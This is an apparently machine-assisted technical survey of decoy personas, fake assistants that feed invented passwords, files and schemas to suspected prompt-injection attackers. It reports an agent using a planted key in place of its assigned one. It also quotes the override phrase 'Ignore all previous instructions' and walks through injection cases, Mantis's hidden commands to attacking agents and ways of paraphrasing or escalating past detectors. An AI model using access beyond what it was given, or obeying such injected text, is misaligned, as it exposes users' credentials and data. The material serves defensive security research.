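# Decoy personas that answer prompt-injection attackers with fabricated credentials, file listings and schemas

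## What a decoy persona is and how its parts fit together

A decoy persona is a fictional AI assistant that takes over a conversation once a message looks like an attack and answers the sender with invented passwords, file listings and database structures. The sender is not told about the switch. The persona's replies come from either a second language model instructed to play the part or a simple program that picks from prepared answers. The real assistant, or production agent, continues to serve ordinary users and keeps access to the real data and tools.

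A detector scores each message or session for signs of attack, and a switch sends the suspicious ones to the decoy. This silent rerouting is called diversion, and a false diversion is one that diverts a legitimate user. Few people have tested the whole arrangement, so most of the evidence comes from related work on network security and on AI programs that break into computers.

### Prompt injection

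A language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this with text written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) divides such text into the target instructions, which state what the attacker wants, and an execution trigger, a phrase that gets the model to treat those instructions as commands. The best-known trigger is "Ignore all previous instructions."

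In direct injection, the attacker types the text into a chat window or sends it through an API. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in something the model will read while working for somebody else. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a post on a personal blog, lists a README file, a web page and a database row as possible hiding places, and says the hidden text typically aims to make the agent find credentials and send them to the attacker. The distinction matters for decoy personas because it determines who reads the model's answer.

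### Honeypots and honeytokens

A honeypot is a system deliberately set up with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect and the defender does not have to work out whether a visitor means harm. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, takes this definition from network security, where it has been used for decades.

A honeytoken applies the same idea to data. It is a fake credential or record whose use raises an alert. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of fake credentials against AI attackers, cites the example of honeywords, which are decoy passwords in a password file. If a thief cracks the file and tries one, the attempt reveals that the file has leaked. *Koney* (2025), which describes a tool for placing decoys among cloud applications, uses "honeytoken" more narrowly, for a few lines of sensitive-looking text, and calls a whole fake file, such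 as a PDF, a honeydocument.

A decoy persona has only part of this advantage, because its visitors came to an ordinary assistant and a detector guessed that they were hostile. Contact with the decoy therefore shows little more than that the detector gave a high score. Later use of an invented password is stronger evidence, because somebody had to take it from the conversation and try it, although an honest user who was diverted by mistake might do that too.

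The idea of a decoy persona is older than the term. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2002 work on decoys and 2005 work on moving a flagged attacker to a copy of the service. By 2024, language models were simulating the decoy machine. *HoneyGPT* (2024) used one to answer commands in a simulated terminal, and Schroeder's *GPTHoney* (2024) simulated a Linux system. Splunk, a vendor, later described a similar open-source prototype in *Introducing DECEIVE*. Late in 2024, researchers turned to attackers that were themselves language models. Reworr and Volkov put honeypots on the public internet to spot AI hacking agents, and Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, which uses prompt injection against such agents. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) released CHeaT, a tool that plants traps in ordinary files. *AgentSnare* (2026) and *AgentTrap*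 (2026) describe decoys that grow or escalate as the attack proceeds. Jin's *HoneyRoute* (2026) moved the decoy to the model-serving layer, the gateway between callers and a language model, where a router passes hostile-looking requests to a substitute. CounterCraft, a vendor, advertises decoy AI assistants for the same kind of attacker.

The simulated shells are the simplest example of the mechanism. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published one that fits on a page or two. The program waits for a network connection, asks for a username and password, and accepts "admin" and "password123". It then adds each command it receives to a history and sends the whole history to a language model, with an instruction to act as a Linux shell and return only what a shell would print. The program never runs the commands. With a different paragraph of instructions, the model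 imitates a smart fridge instead of a junior programmer's computer. A decoy persona built on a language model works the same way, but produces an assistant's replies instead of terminal output.

### Why a defender might answer falsely

The usual response to a suspected injection is a refusal. Victoria, in *Why Blocking Prompt Injection Is Wrong*, objects that an attacker who gets a refusal learns that the message failed, changes it and tries again. A false answer hides the failure, at least for a while.

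How much a refusal helps an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can find a wording that passes. Jin tested this with a simulated attacker that could see the detector's numerical scores, which reveal more than a refusal does. For each of 40 attacks that the detector had caught, the attacker wrote five paraphrases a round for four rounds and kept the lowest-scoring one. One of the 40 attacks scored below the detection threshold. This is a single author's test of his own detector and covers only paraphrasing, but it is evidence against the idea that a persistent attacker will always get past blocking.

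Keeping the conversation going also lets defenders record the attacker's methods, and it uses up the attacker's time and money on invented material. Deception may even help when the attacker suspects it. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026), written for Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials, quotes OpenAI's advice to defenders at the Black Hat security conference that honeytokens "can introduce uncertainty into the agents' behavior". On this view, an agent that can't tell whether a password is an alarm will move more slowly.

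A fabricated key fails when the attacker tries it against the real service, so a decoy persona only delays the attacker's discovery that the key is fake. A legitimate user who is diverted by mistake receives invented data without warning, whereas a refusal would at least have told them that something was wrong. The decoy also leaves the weakness in the production agent unfixed. *Optional Traps* points out that few studies compare deception with a control that has the same hardening and no decoys. Until more do, the case for a decoy over a well-made refusal rests mostly on argument.

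### One message through MIRAGE

MIRAGE is an open-source project that Victoria Fonareva entered in a lablab.ai hackathon on AI agent security in May 2026. Its term for the fictional assistant is DecoyPersona, and its design is simple enough to follow from end to end. The account below combines Fonareva (2026), *How to Protect Your AI Agents from Prompt Injection Attacks*, with BrightGir, *MIRAGE*, the documentation in the project's code repository. In Fonareva's example, an outside agent sends the message "show me config.py".

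1. The message arrives at the chat address with a session identifier. Lobster Trap, a prompt-inspection program from the company Veea, gives it a risk score between 0.0 and 1.0. It looks for injection patterns, attempts to change the assistant's role, disguised text, requests for credentials and attempts to extract data.
2. MIRAGE compares the score with a threshold, 0.6 by default. A lower score sends the message on to the real model. A score of 0.6 or more sends it to a component named Switcher.
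3. Switcher marks the session as a honeypot in Redis, a fast database that MIRAGE uses for session records. The mark is there to keep the session with the decoy from then on.
4. Switcher loads a persona, for instance a finance assistant. A comment in Fonareva's code describes a choice by detected intent, while the line below it simply fetches the persona whose identifier the session already carries.
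5. A language model from Google or OpenAI writes the decoy's reply, with a limit of 10 seconds.
6. MIRAGE saves a record of the attack and returns the reply. It tags its records with techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and shows the session on a live dashboard.

In the example, the reply is a directory listing with some environment files and a config.py under /app/secrets/. Fonareva expects the attacking agent to save that path in its long-term memory and return to it in later sessions, spending money on each visit. She gives no transcript or measurement to support this, and an agent that checks the path once and deletes the note would not keep returning.

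The order of the last two steps can leave attacks unrecorded. If the model fails or times out, the printed code returns "Processing..." and stops before saving the message to the attack log. The attacker also gets a fixed phrase that is easy to recognise. Saving the message before calling the model would prevent the missing record. The same excerpt ignores errors when it loads the persona and when it saves the record, and it gives the model only the persona and the latest message. Fonareva writes that Redis keeps the fictional story consistent across a session, but the excerpt does not show how earlier inventions reach the model. She presents it as a simplified version, so the full program may well do better.

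An operator can also "burn" a session from the dashboard. MIRAGE then keeps the evidence indefinitely and rejects every further request from that agent with an error code. The decoy is meant to avoid giving the attacker signals like this error, so the defender has presumably learned enough by then.

Fonareva writes in one article that the software took a week to build and in the other that it took 48 hours. BrightGir labels it alpha and advises against using it in production without additional hardening. MIRAGE is useful as a worked design, but it offers no evidence that the design works. According to the documentation, the attacker gets a response they "can't distinguish from the real one". Neither the documentation nor the articles report a test of that claim, and no outside group appears to have published an evaluation.

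### Three kinds of opponent

A diverted message may come from a person, an automated search or an attack agent, and each can check the decoy's answers in different ways.

A suspicious human attacker can ask the same question twice, compare the answers with what they know of the company, or open a second session to see whether the assistant behaves differently. They can also try a password themselves outside the chat. Cisco Talos offers its simulated shell as a trap for automated attackers and does not expect it to fool a skilled human for long.

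An automated search sends many versions of an attack and keeps the ones that score best. Often the score comes from a second language model, the attacker's judge, which reads each reply and decides whether it shows success. Such a judge sees text. If a reply contains something shaped like a database password, the judge may record a success and the search may stop there, with a worthless result. The judge cannot discover that the password is false unless the attacker adds a step that tries it. (Jin's paraphrasing attacker was a search as well, but it followed the detector's score and had no need of a judge.)

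An attack agent is a language-model program that plans and carries out attacks with tools. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, executes it, reads the response and plans again. It can therefore check a claim by logging in with the password, requesting the file or connecting to the named database, if it has access to those systems. An agent that can reach only the chat is limited to asking more questions and looking for contradictions, but one that can also reach the real login page can expose an invented account with a single attempt, unless the defender has set up a decoy behind that account too.

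The agents of 2024 made little use of these opportunities, as tests of Mantis show. Its decoys are services that look easy to attack, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Once an agent has broken in, Mantis adds an instruction to the server's response, using control codes to keep the text off a human's screen. The instruction tells the agent that it has almost succeeded and must run one more command. In one variant, the command gives the defender control of the attacker's own computer, a form of hacking back that raises legal and ethical problems. Another variant leads the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with names like "db_backups". The test agents kept going deeper without turning back, even when a single listing held thousands of folders, which the researchers thought would make any human operator suspicious at once. Pasquini and colleagues report that Mantis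 worked more than 95% of the time in tests on practice machines with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That figure does not carry over directly to a decoy persona. Mantis succeeds when the attacking model obeys an injected command, whereas a persona only needs the attacker to accept its fabrications as real. CHeaT is a closer comparison because most of its 15 techniques work without prompt injection. The defender plants misleading strings in logs, file names and configuration files before the attack begins. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used it to protect 11 practice machines, with a 100% success rate. They attribute the agents' weakness partly to trust, since an agent treats the data it collects as valid where a person might question an inconsistency, and partly to limited memory. PentestGPT, a well-known attack program, kept only its last five commands in its chat history, so it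 could easily miss a contradiction with something earlier. The researchers also assumed that no human steps in when an agent gets stuck, but a person reading the agent's log might question data that the agent accepts.

Both sets of results come from models that are now old, and there are signs that the weakness depends heavily on what the attacker tells the agent to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack agent called Rouxii that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the usual clues, and in 19% when they did not. Those were network honeypots, and the clues were specific to them. Still, adding a paragraph to a prompt takes an attacker almost no effort, so a designer who relies on a gullible agent is assuming that nobody has warned it.

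### Who reads the reply

A decoy persona works only if the attacker reads its replies. Attackers do read them in direct injection but usually not in indirect injection, which is the main limit on what a decoy persona can do.

An employee might ask a company's assistant to summarise a supplier's web page that contains hidden text telling the assistant to find an access key and send it to an outside server. The attacker is not in the conversation and sees only what arrives at that server. If a detector notices the hidden text and diverts the session to a decoy persona, the employee receives the fabricated reply, which could be a false summary or an invented file listing. The attacker receives nothing, much as if the defender had blocked the request. A plain warning would serve the employee and the defender better.

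MIRAGE's documented design has another gap. Lobster Trap scores messages that arrive through the chat address, but the documentation describes no check on web pages the production agent later opens with its own tools.

Fabricated values can still help the defender in an indirect attack, without a persona, if they reach the attacker along with the stolen data. The defender has to either place a honeytoken where the production agent will find it when searching for secrets, or substitute false values in the outgoing message. Any later use of the fake key then raises an alert.

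*Beyond Pattern Matching* describes another trap that works even if the attacker never sees a reply. The defender adds fake tools to the production agent's tool list, with names such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump", that no legitimate task needs. If hidden text causes the agent to call one, the call alerts the defender.

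## Deciding which messages go to the decoy

A defender can send messages to the decoy based on the detector's score for a single message, the way scores change during a conversation, or contact with a trap such as a fake tool. The choice matters most for legitimate users, because any whom the detector flags receive invented data. An attacker whom the detector misses reaches the production agent, as they would without a decoy. Where attacks are rare, legitimate users can easily make up most of the decoy's visitors, even if the detector did well in a test.

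### Scoring a single message

Jin's HoneyRoute has the most fully documented router. It passes each message through an embedding model, which turns text into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. This model is frozen, so later training doesn't change it. Seven small classifiers, one for each type of attack, then use the numbers to produce scores between 0 and 1. The types include jailbreaks, malicious code, theft of sensitive information and abuse of computing resources. Each classifier has only about 70,000 parameters, so a defender can train one for a new type of attack in minutes without retraining the others.

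Each classifier has its own threshold. HoneyRoute divides every score s by the matching threshold τ and diverts the message if the largest ratio reaches 1:

max(s₁/τ₁, s₂/τ₂, …, s₇/τ₇) ≥ 1

Suppose the malicious-code classifier gives a message 0.45 against a threshold of 0.60, and the information-theft classifier gives it 0.42 against a threshold of 0.40. The ratios of score to threshold are 0.75 and 1.05. The message goes to the honeypot because of the information-theft score, even though that score is lower.

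Jin tested the router on 103 items, 61 of them malicious, with a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier. It caught 91.8% of the attacks (its recall), and 90.3% of the items it flagged were attacks (its precision). The median delay was 38 milliseconds.

He also tried guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. SingGuard-8B classified every item correctly but took 14.8 seconds per message. A combination that sent SingGuard only the doubtful messages still sent it 56% of all messages, so its median delay was almost as long. Jin's headline claim that his router is 385 times faster is a comparison with this combination. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, took 68 milliseconds, caught 88.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. On these figures it looks like the better choice for a decoy that invents data, although it needs its own 24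 GB deployment.

A larger test, on about 1,100 items, gave a similar result. The router caught 98% of attacks with 82% precision, while Llama Guard 4 caught 92.2% with 96.7% precision. The set contained 600 attacks and some 500 benign items, so those percentages imply roughly 129 false alarms for the router and 19 for Llama Guard 4. Jin accepts the router's false alarms because he considers a missed attack worse than a false diversion. That is defensible when the substitute is a trained copy that answers ordinary questions much as the production model would, as one of his does, but much harder to defend when the substitute makes up passwords and files.

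### The base rate

Precision depends on the share of test items that are attacks. In Jin's smaller test, that share was 59%, far higher than it would be in most services' traffic.

His figures imply a false-alarm rate of 14.3%, a measure that does not depend on that share. The router caught 56 of the 61 attacks. If those 56 made up 90.3% of the flagged items, it flagged 62 items in all, so six of the 42 benign items were false alarms.

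If a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, the router diverts about 92 of the attacks. It also diverts 14.3% of the 99,900 legitimate messages, or about 14,300. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks diverted | Legitimate messages diverted | Share of diverted messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 92 | 14,271 | 0.6% |
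| 7% | 92 | 6,993 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 92 | 999 | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 100 | 48% |

Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than nine in ten diverted messages come from legitimate users. The rate has to fall below about one in a thousand before attacks make up half of the decoy's traffic. Actual results would normally be worse than the table shows, because it holds recall constant and a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

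Forty-two benign items are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 28%, and the items may be harder to classify than everyday traffic. Jin's tests on ordinary requests also gave rates far above one in a thousand. HoneyRoute diverted seven of the 100 production requests he mixed into a load test. In his fidelity experiment, 22% of 300 requests scored above 0.7, a stricter cut-off, mainly because long instructions tend to score high.

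Jin also reports a false-positive rate of zero at 95% recall, which cannot be true of the same pooled scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the router catches 91.8% of attacks and raises six false alarms. Catching 95% would require a lower threshold, which cannot reduce the number of false alarms, so the false-positive rate at 95% recall must be at least 14%.

He may have calculated the zero separately for each type of attack. He reports that each classifier separates attacks from benign items perfectly within its own domain, while the pooled scores overlap. But a benign message is diverted if any of the seven classifiers wrongly flags it. If each wrongly flagged 2% of benign messages, independently of the others, together they would flag about 13%. Giving each classifier its own threshold did not solve the problem. The resulting F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912, whereas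 95% recall with no false alarms would give 0.974, so a designer should plan around the 14%.

### What a false diversion does

Suppose a database administrator asks her company's assistant to list the columns in the customer table and mentions that she has admin rights, and the detector flags her message. A refusal would delay her by a few minutes. If the decoy answers with an invented schema instead, she may write a script for columns that do not exist, or tell an auditor that the company stores data it has never collected. If the decoy also offers a password and she tries it, the honeytoken alert makes her look like a confirmed attacker.

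Security staff are the most likely to be sent to the decoy by mistake because their requests sound like attacks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching software or someone planning to break into it. No classifier can tell which from the words alone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes people who were refused help, or in one case reported an account ban, while using AI tools to reverse-engineer devices. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks largely accidental.

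Jin found the same weakness in HoneyRoute, which misrouted nine of 30 questions about defensive security, such as how to harden a web application firewall. He then trained an eighth small classifier on 37 harmless security questions and 40 attacks, and let it cancel a diversion when the original score was between 0.5 and 0.8. Misrouting fell to one question in 30, and Jin reports no loss of attack recall. The result is encouraging for so little training data, but 30 questions are a small test. The cancellation also gives attackers a reason to write like security researchers. The main router had caught all 83 attacks that Jin disguised with academic wording, translation requests or code comments, but he does not report running those attacks against the version with the eighth classifier.

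Language is another source of unfair errors. HoneyRoute wrongly flagged 43 benign technical questions in Chinese in the larger test, although it missed no Chinese attacks. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an injection classifier from ProtectAI flagged 2.1% of benign English prompts, 75% of benign Arabic ones and 97.5% of benign Kurdish ones. With that classifier in front of a decoy persona, almost every Kurdish speaker would be talking to the decoy. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms in any of the three languages, but it caught only about 1% of the attacks. An overall false-alarm rate can hide these differences, so a defender needs to measure the rate separately for each language and job users bring to the service.

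A detector can flag a conversation even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's safety checks also cover memory, files and search results, any of which can trigger them. Similarly, an employee could trigger a decoy's detector by uploading an incident report that contains a copied attack.

AI companies already send flagged requests to a different model, though unlike a decoy, that model answers honestly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a deliberate "safety margin" that makes the classifiers trigger on requests the company knows are probably benign. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure of fewer than 5% of sessions falling back to another model. That rate may be acceptable when the switch is visible and the other model is only slightly weaker. If the same classifier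 setting sent messages to a decoy persona, as many as one session in 20 could receive invented data.

Anthropic also tried safeguards that users could not see. According to its announcement, copied in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while the company could target an invisible one more narrowly and expected very few false positives. After complaints, it made the safeguards visible, and flagged requests now switch openly to another model. A decoy persona depends on keeping the switch secret and also gives users false information, so its operator should expect at least as much anger from users who find out.

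### Following scores across a conversation

An attacker can spread a request over several turns so that no single message looks hostile. Jin had a language model write 14 such attacks and 30 harmless conversations, then ran every turn through HoneyRoute. Diverting a conversation when any single message crossed the suspicion threshold caught all 14 attacks but also flagged 73% of the harmless conversations. Adding up suspicion scores over each conversation flagged 97% of the harmless ones, because ordinary messages in this test scored just below the threshold and the total kept growing.

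The trend in the scores separated attacks from harmless conversations much better. The average ratio of score to threshold rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.51 on the fifth in the attacks, but stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 in the harmless conversations. Jin fitted a straight line through each conversation's ratios and flagged the conversation if the line rose by at least 0.05 per turn and the last ratio was at least 1.1. This rule caught all 14 attacks and flagged two of the 30 harmless conversations.

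He had chosen and tested those numbers on the same conversations, so he repeated the experiment with new ones. He used 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations to set the thresholds, including a higher one of 1.2 for single messages. On the remaining conversations, the combined rule caught all 35 attacks, after 2.8 turns on average, and flagged two of the 25 harmless conversations, or 8%. With only 25 harmless conversations, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

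Jin then asked the model to write attacks that would evade the rule by escalating slowly, alternating between bold and mild requests, or inserting harmless chat. HoneyRoute caught 42 of 43, missing one conversation in which even the harmful request scored below the threshold. However, these attackers could not adjust their messages in response to the scores.

A model wrote both the attacks and the harmless conversations, which makes the clean separation less convincing. A real user debugging a login failure, for example, may start with a general question and end by asking for the contents of a credentials file, and their scores could climb just as an attacker's do.

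Waiting for a trend also makes a decoy persona harder to sustain, because the production agent has already answered the earlier messages truthfully by the time the rule fires, and the decoy has to continue the conversation without contradicting those answers. In Jin's first set of attacks, a version of the rule that used only the turns so far fired before the final harmful request in six cases and on the request itself in the other eight. That is early enough to send the most dangerous request to the decoy, but the attacker can compare the decoy's reply with several real ones.

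Session records can also reveal someone testing the detector. *Beyond Pattern Matching* includes a tracker that counts near-misses, messages that score just below the threshold. It keeps a moving average for each source and lowers the threshold for that source when near-misses become frequent. In the demonstration, where the normal threshold was 0.70, one source sent ten messages that scored 0.65. The tracker then blocked an eleventh at 0.63 but let through a message with the same score from another source. A security engineer with a list of borderline questions would produce the same pattern, so near-misses are a better reason to restrict a source than to send its messages to the decoy.

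### Traps that ordinary work does not touch

Traps detect attacks from what the agent does, so they are less sensitive to wording and language. Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield checks each tool call before it runs. It looks for calls to fake tools that it has added to the agent's list, with names such as "export_all_user_data", and for outgoing calls that contain any of five fake credentials it has planted. It also compares values such as bank account numbers and email domains with a list of approved ones.

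Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield against only indirect injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents doing banking, messaging, travel and office work. It raised an alarm on 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts, depending on the model. The agents ignored most of the remaining attempts, so there was often nothing to detect. Of the attacks the researchers counted as successful, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

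Those success counts are hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper, which reports that GPT-5-mini carried out none of the attacks even without a defence, and that GPT-4o-mini carried out 10% of 512, or about 51. The paper does not explain the difference. If a run counted as successful partly because it triggered a trap, the detection rate would automatically be high.

The approved-value list also triggered most of the alerts. On GPT-4o-mini, it fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. On Llama 3.3, no agent called a fake tool. A legitimate user who pays a new supplier would set off the list, so it is not a trap in the usual sense. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary tasks, but the test used only one model and a simulated world whose legitimate values the researchers could list in advance. Zero in 485 is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate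 of 0.79%, or about 790 in 100,000 tasks.

Warning an agent about the traps didn't reliably help the attacker. Some injected messages included an explicit warning that a particular tool was a trap, and agents still called fake tools 87 times. But an attack that uses only real tools and approved values, such as an email to a contact already on the approved list, would get past every layer.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* claims 100% precision for its fake tools on the grounds that no benign request leads to names like "admin_shell". This claim is inferred from the design and supported by 20 software tests, but it was not tested with users. The detector fires on actual calls to a fake tool, with a confidence of 1.0, and on any text that mentions the tool's name, with a confidence of 0.95. An administrator who pastes in a log containing "admin_shell" would therefore trigger it without doing anything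 wrong. A defender should use only actual calls and replace the five default names, since anyone can look them up.

Even a real call does not prove hostility when the client is an AI agent. In one trial in *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a planted key it found on a debug page, and lost its access. The paper recommends treating such contact as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as a 15-minute block.

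Placement affects how many attackers a trap catches. In the same paper's first experiment, an attack agent found a genuine leaked key, used it and never touched the decoys nearby. When a fake key replaced the leaked one, agents used it in 19 of 20 sessions. These were small models attacking a single mock service, but the result plausibly extends to fake tools, since an attacker who can get what they want from a real tool has no reason to call a fake one such as "admin_shell".

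Before diverting anyone to a decoy persona, the defender also has to know who caused the trap contact. After an indirect injection, like those in the AgentShield test, the person in the chat is the victim, so the defender should stop the tool call and warn them. Trap contact is a good reason to divert a sender only when their own message led the agent to make the call.

### Refusing first and diverting later

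MIRAGE uses a single cut-off of 0.6 to send each message to either the real model or the decoy. A safer design adds a middle range in which the production agent refuses the request or answers with its sensitive tools switched off. The sender can then see that something is wrong and rephrase. An attacker also learns that something is wrong, but Jin's paraphrasing experiment suggests that this may help them less than expected.

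The decoy should then receive only messages with a high score and a second sign of hostility. If a second test wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages and caught 90% of attacks, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the 14,271 false diversions in the earlier example would fall to about 143. The decoy would still receive about 83 of the 100 attacks. But the errors would overlap, because if one text classifier wrongly flags the security engineer's messages, another often will too. The errors of a text score and a trap call should overlap less than those of two text scores.

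The second sign also has to come from outside the decoy, since an honest user may try a password that the persona gave them.

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, get their second signal by asking the user a question. Their jailbreak defence keeps answering the user safely while a second model adds a follow-up question related to the topic. The question contains no usable instructions, but it invites someone with bad intentions to say more about what they want. Another model then judges the reply. They report that the system defended successfully in 98.05% of cases, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. The test data contained no benign messages, so the result doesn't show how often the questions would make an innocent person look guilty. Still, delaying the decision this way is much less disruptive to legitimate users than diverting them immediately,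 since a wrongly suspected user gets only an odd question.

Delaying the move to the decoy leaves the production agent exposed. The router in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* also waits for confirmation before moving a suspect, and the paper identifies requests that reach the real service before then as the main remaining risk. Switching off sensitive tools as soon as suspicion arises would reduce that risk without giving anyone false information.

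Legitimate users sent to the decoy also need a way back. OpenAI shows some users a message that their request needs additional safety checks and lets them retry with a faster model. Its trusted-access scheme lets people doing legitimate security work continue without interruption. A decoy can't display such a message without revealing itself, so the way back has to be outside the conversation. A company could let staff verify their identity through its normal login page and then start a new session with the production agent. It could also exempt verified security staff from diversion and rely on refusals for them, although anyone using a stolen staff account would get the same exemption. The company should later tell anyone it diverted by mistake which answers were false.

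That is only possible if someone reviews the diverted sessions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the earlier example produces about 1,090 diverted messages, which would take a reviewer about 36 hours at two minutes each. At 14.3%, reviewing about 14,400 messages would take roughly 480 hours, so most of the false information would go uncorrected. In practice, the reviewer's capacity therefore limits how many messages the detector may divert. Reviews also supply examples for retraining, much as 37 harmless questions were enough to train Jin's correction classifier. Before releasing a retrained classifier, Jin checks that its recall and false-alarm rate stay within fixed limits, which is sensible when the new examples come from disputed cases.

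### Diverting one message or the whole session

HoneyRoute chooses a model separately for each request, while MIRAGE marks the session and keeps it with the decoy. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an arrangement for OpenAI's Codex coding tool that had elements of both. OpenAI sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, and repeated flags could reroute everything from that account until the user resolved them or the restriction expired. The user could see the change in the product and in the response logs.

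If the system diverts only the flagged message, a legitimate user flagged by mistake gets just one false answer, but an attacker can easily expose the decoy. Suppose the decoy lists a file called config.py, and the attacker then asks an innocent-looking question about it. The follow-up scores low, so it goes to the production agent, which has no such file. If the production agent can see the earlier exchange, it may instead accept the file as real and include false data in its own answers.

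Keeping the whole session with the decoy avoids both problems, but it makes each false alarm more serious and gives the detector more chances to raise one. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-message conversation has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. At 14.3%, the chance is 79%. The problem also appears in Jin's results for single-message diversion, where the detector flagged 73% of harmless conversations.

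How long the diversion lasts should therefore depend on what triggered it. A high score on one message justifies refusing that message. A second, independent sign can justify moving the session to the decoy, where it should stay until it ends. If the session returned to the production agent after 15 minutes, by analogy with the temporary block in *Optional Traps*, the attacker would see files suddenly disappear. Closing the session and requiring a new login avoids that inconsistency and lets a legitimate user start over.

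The router also has to recognise the session, and an attacker who opens a new one starts with a clean record. Linking sessions by network address would make this harder, but many people in one office may share an address, so a single false alarm could divert all of them to the decoy. Because the decoy gives people false information, linking sessions by signed-in account is safer.

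## Giving the persona a consistent story

A diverted attacker can compare the decoy's answers, and a language model that makes up each answer as it goes will eventually contradict itself. Honeypot designers therefore store the invented facts outside the model, in a ledger that later replies must not contradict. The model supplies new details and wording, while ordinary code keeps track of the facts. *AgentSnare* gives the fullest description of such a ledger, although its decoy is a simulated computer, not a chat assistant.

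### Why a model contradicts itself

A chat model works only from the conversation so far and keeps nothing privately between replies.

Suppose a decoy mentions a configuration file without showing its contents, and the attacker asks whether the database named in it starts with "b". The name could be billing_prod or finance_main, since both fit the conversation so far. The correct answer is yes for the first and no for the second, but the model receives the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to answer yes. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a proof that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot both keep a fact unstated and guarantee consistent answers about it.

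They tested the idea by having models host games of Hangman. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five candidate words that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games. Add-on memory systems that retrieve earlier parts of a conversation did about as badly, because the secret had never appeared there. When a program made the model rewrite a short private note on every turn, the pass rate rose to between 76% and 100%. The same method was less reliable when the model played a patient with a hidden illness, with pass rates from 18% to 96%.

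An attacker can run a similar test by opening two sessions and asking slightly different questions in each. If the service lets callers send the conversation history with each request, the attacker can copy the conversation exactly.

The model can use facts the decoy has already stated in the conversation, but this becomes less reliable in long sessions. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, conclude that earlier language-model honeypots failed mainly by losing track of state, rather than through unconvincing wording. For example, the current directory changes without reason, or the output no longer reflects that the attacker created a file. *LLMHoney* (2025) describes the same risk in a simulated shell, where adding the known files and users to the prompt kept the output consistent in tests. Sending the model less history to save money can make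 the problem worse. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cut the history they sent from forty exchanges to twenty, and a decoy that relied on history alone would lose everything older.

The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the length of the session. Ten invented facts form 45 pairs, and forty form 780. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one contradiction would rise from about 4% to 54%.

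The persona's manner can also change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions across 23 models and found that some drifted much more than others. Condensing the conversation did not reliably reset them, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens moved all of them back towards their usual manner.

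Drift also depends on subject matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found only slight drift in conversations about coding and writing, and much more in those about therapy or philosophy. A decoy's conversations about files and databases are closer to coding, so lost facts are probably a bigger problem than drift. The most damaging change would be for the model to return to its default behaviour and explain that it is an AI with no access to files. A builder can watch for this with a method from *SPASM* (2026). Before each turn, a separate call that the attacker never sees asks the model a fixed set of questions about the persona, and a program compares the answers with those from the start.

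### What the instructions should fix

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the instructions for a jailbreak defence made up of several deceptive agents. Each agent gets an overall objective, separate rules for harmless and hostile questions, a role description and a sample reply. The rules for hostile questions call for misdirection that simulates progress without disclosing anything sensitive, and vague replies are enough for that. A persona that invents specific files and servers also needs limits on what exists in its story and what it may do, as in this example for a freight company's finance assistant.

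| What to fix | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Answers staff questions about invoices | Keeps the persona from turning into a general chatbot |
| Employer | The real company, with its public details unchanged | The attacker can look these up |
| Systems it can reach | One invented file server and one invented database | Every extra system means more facts to keep consistent |
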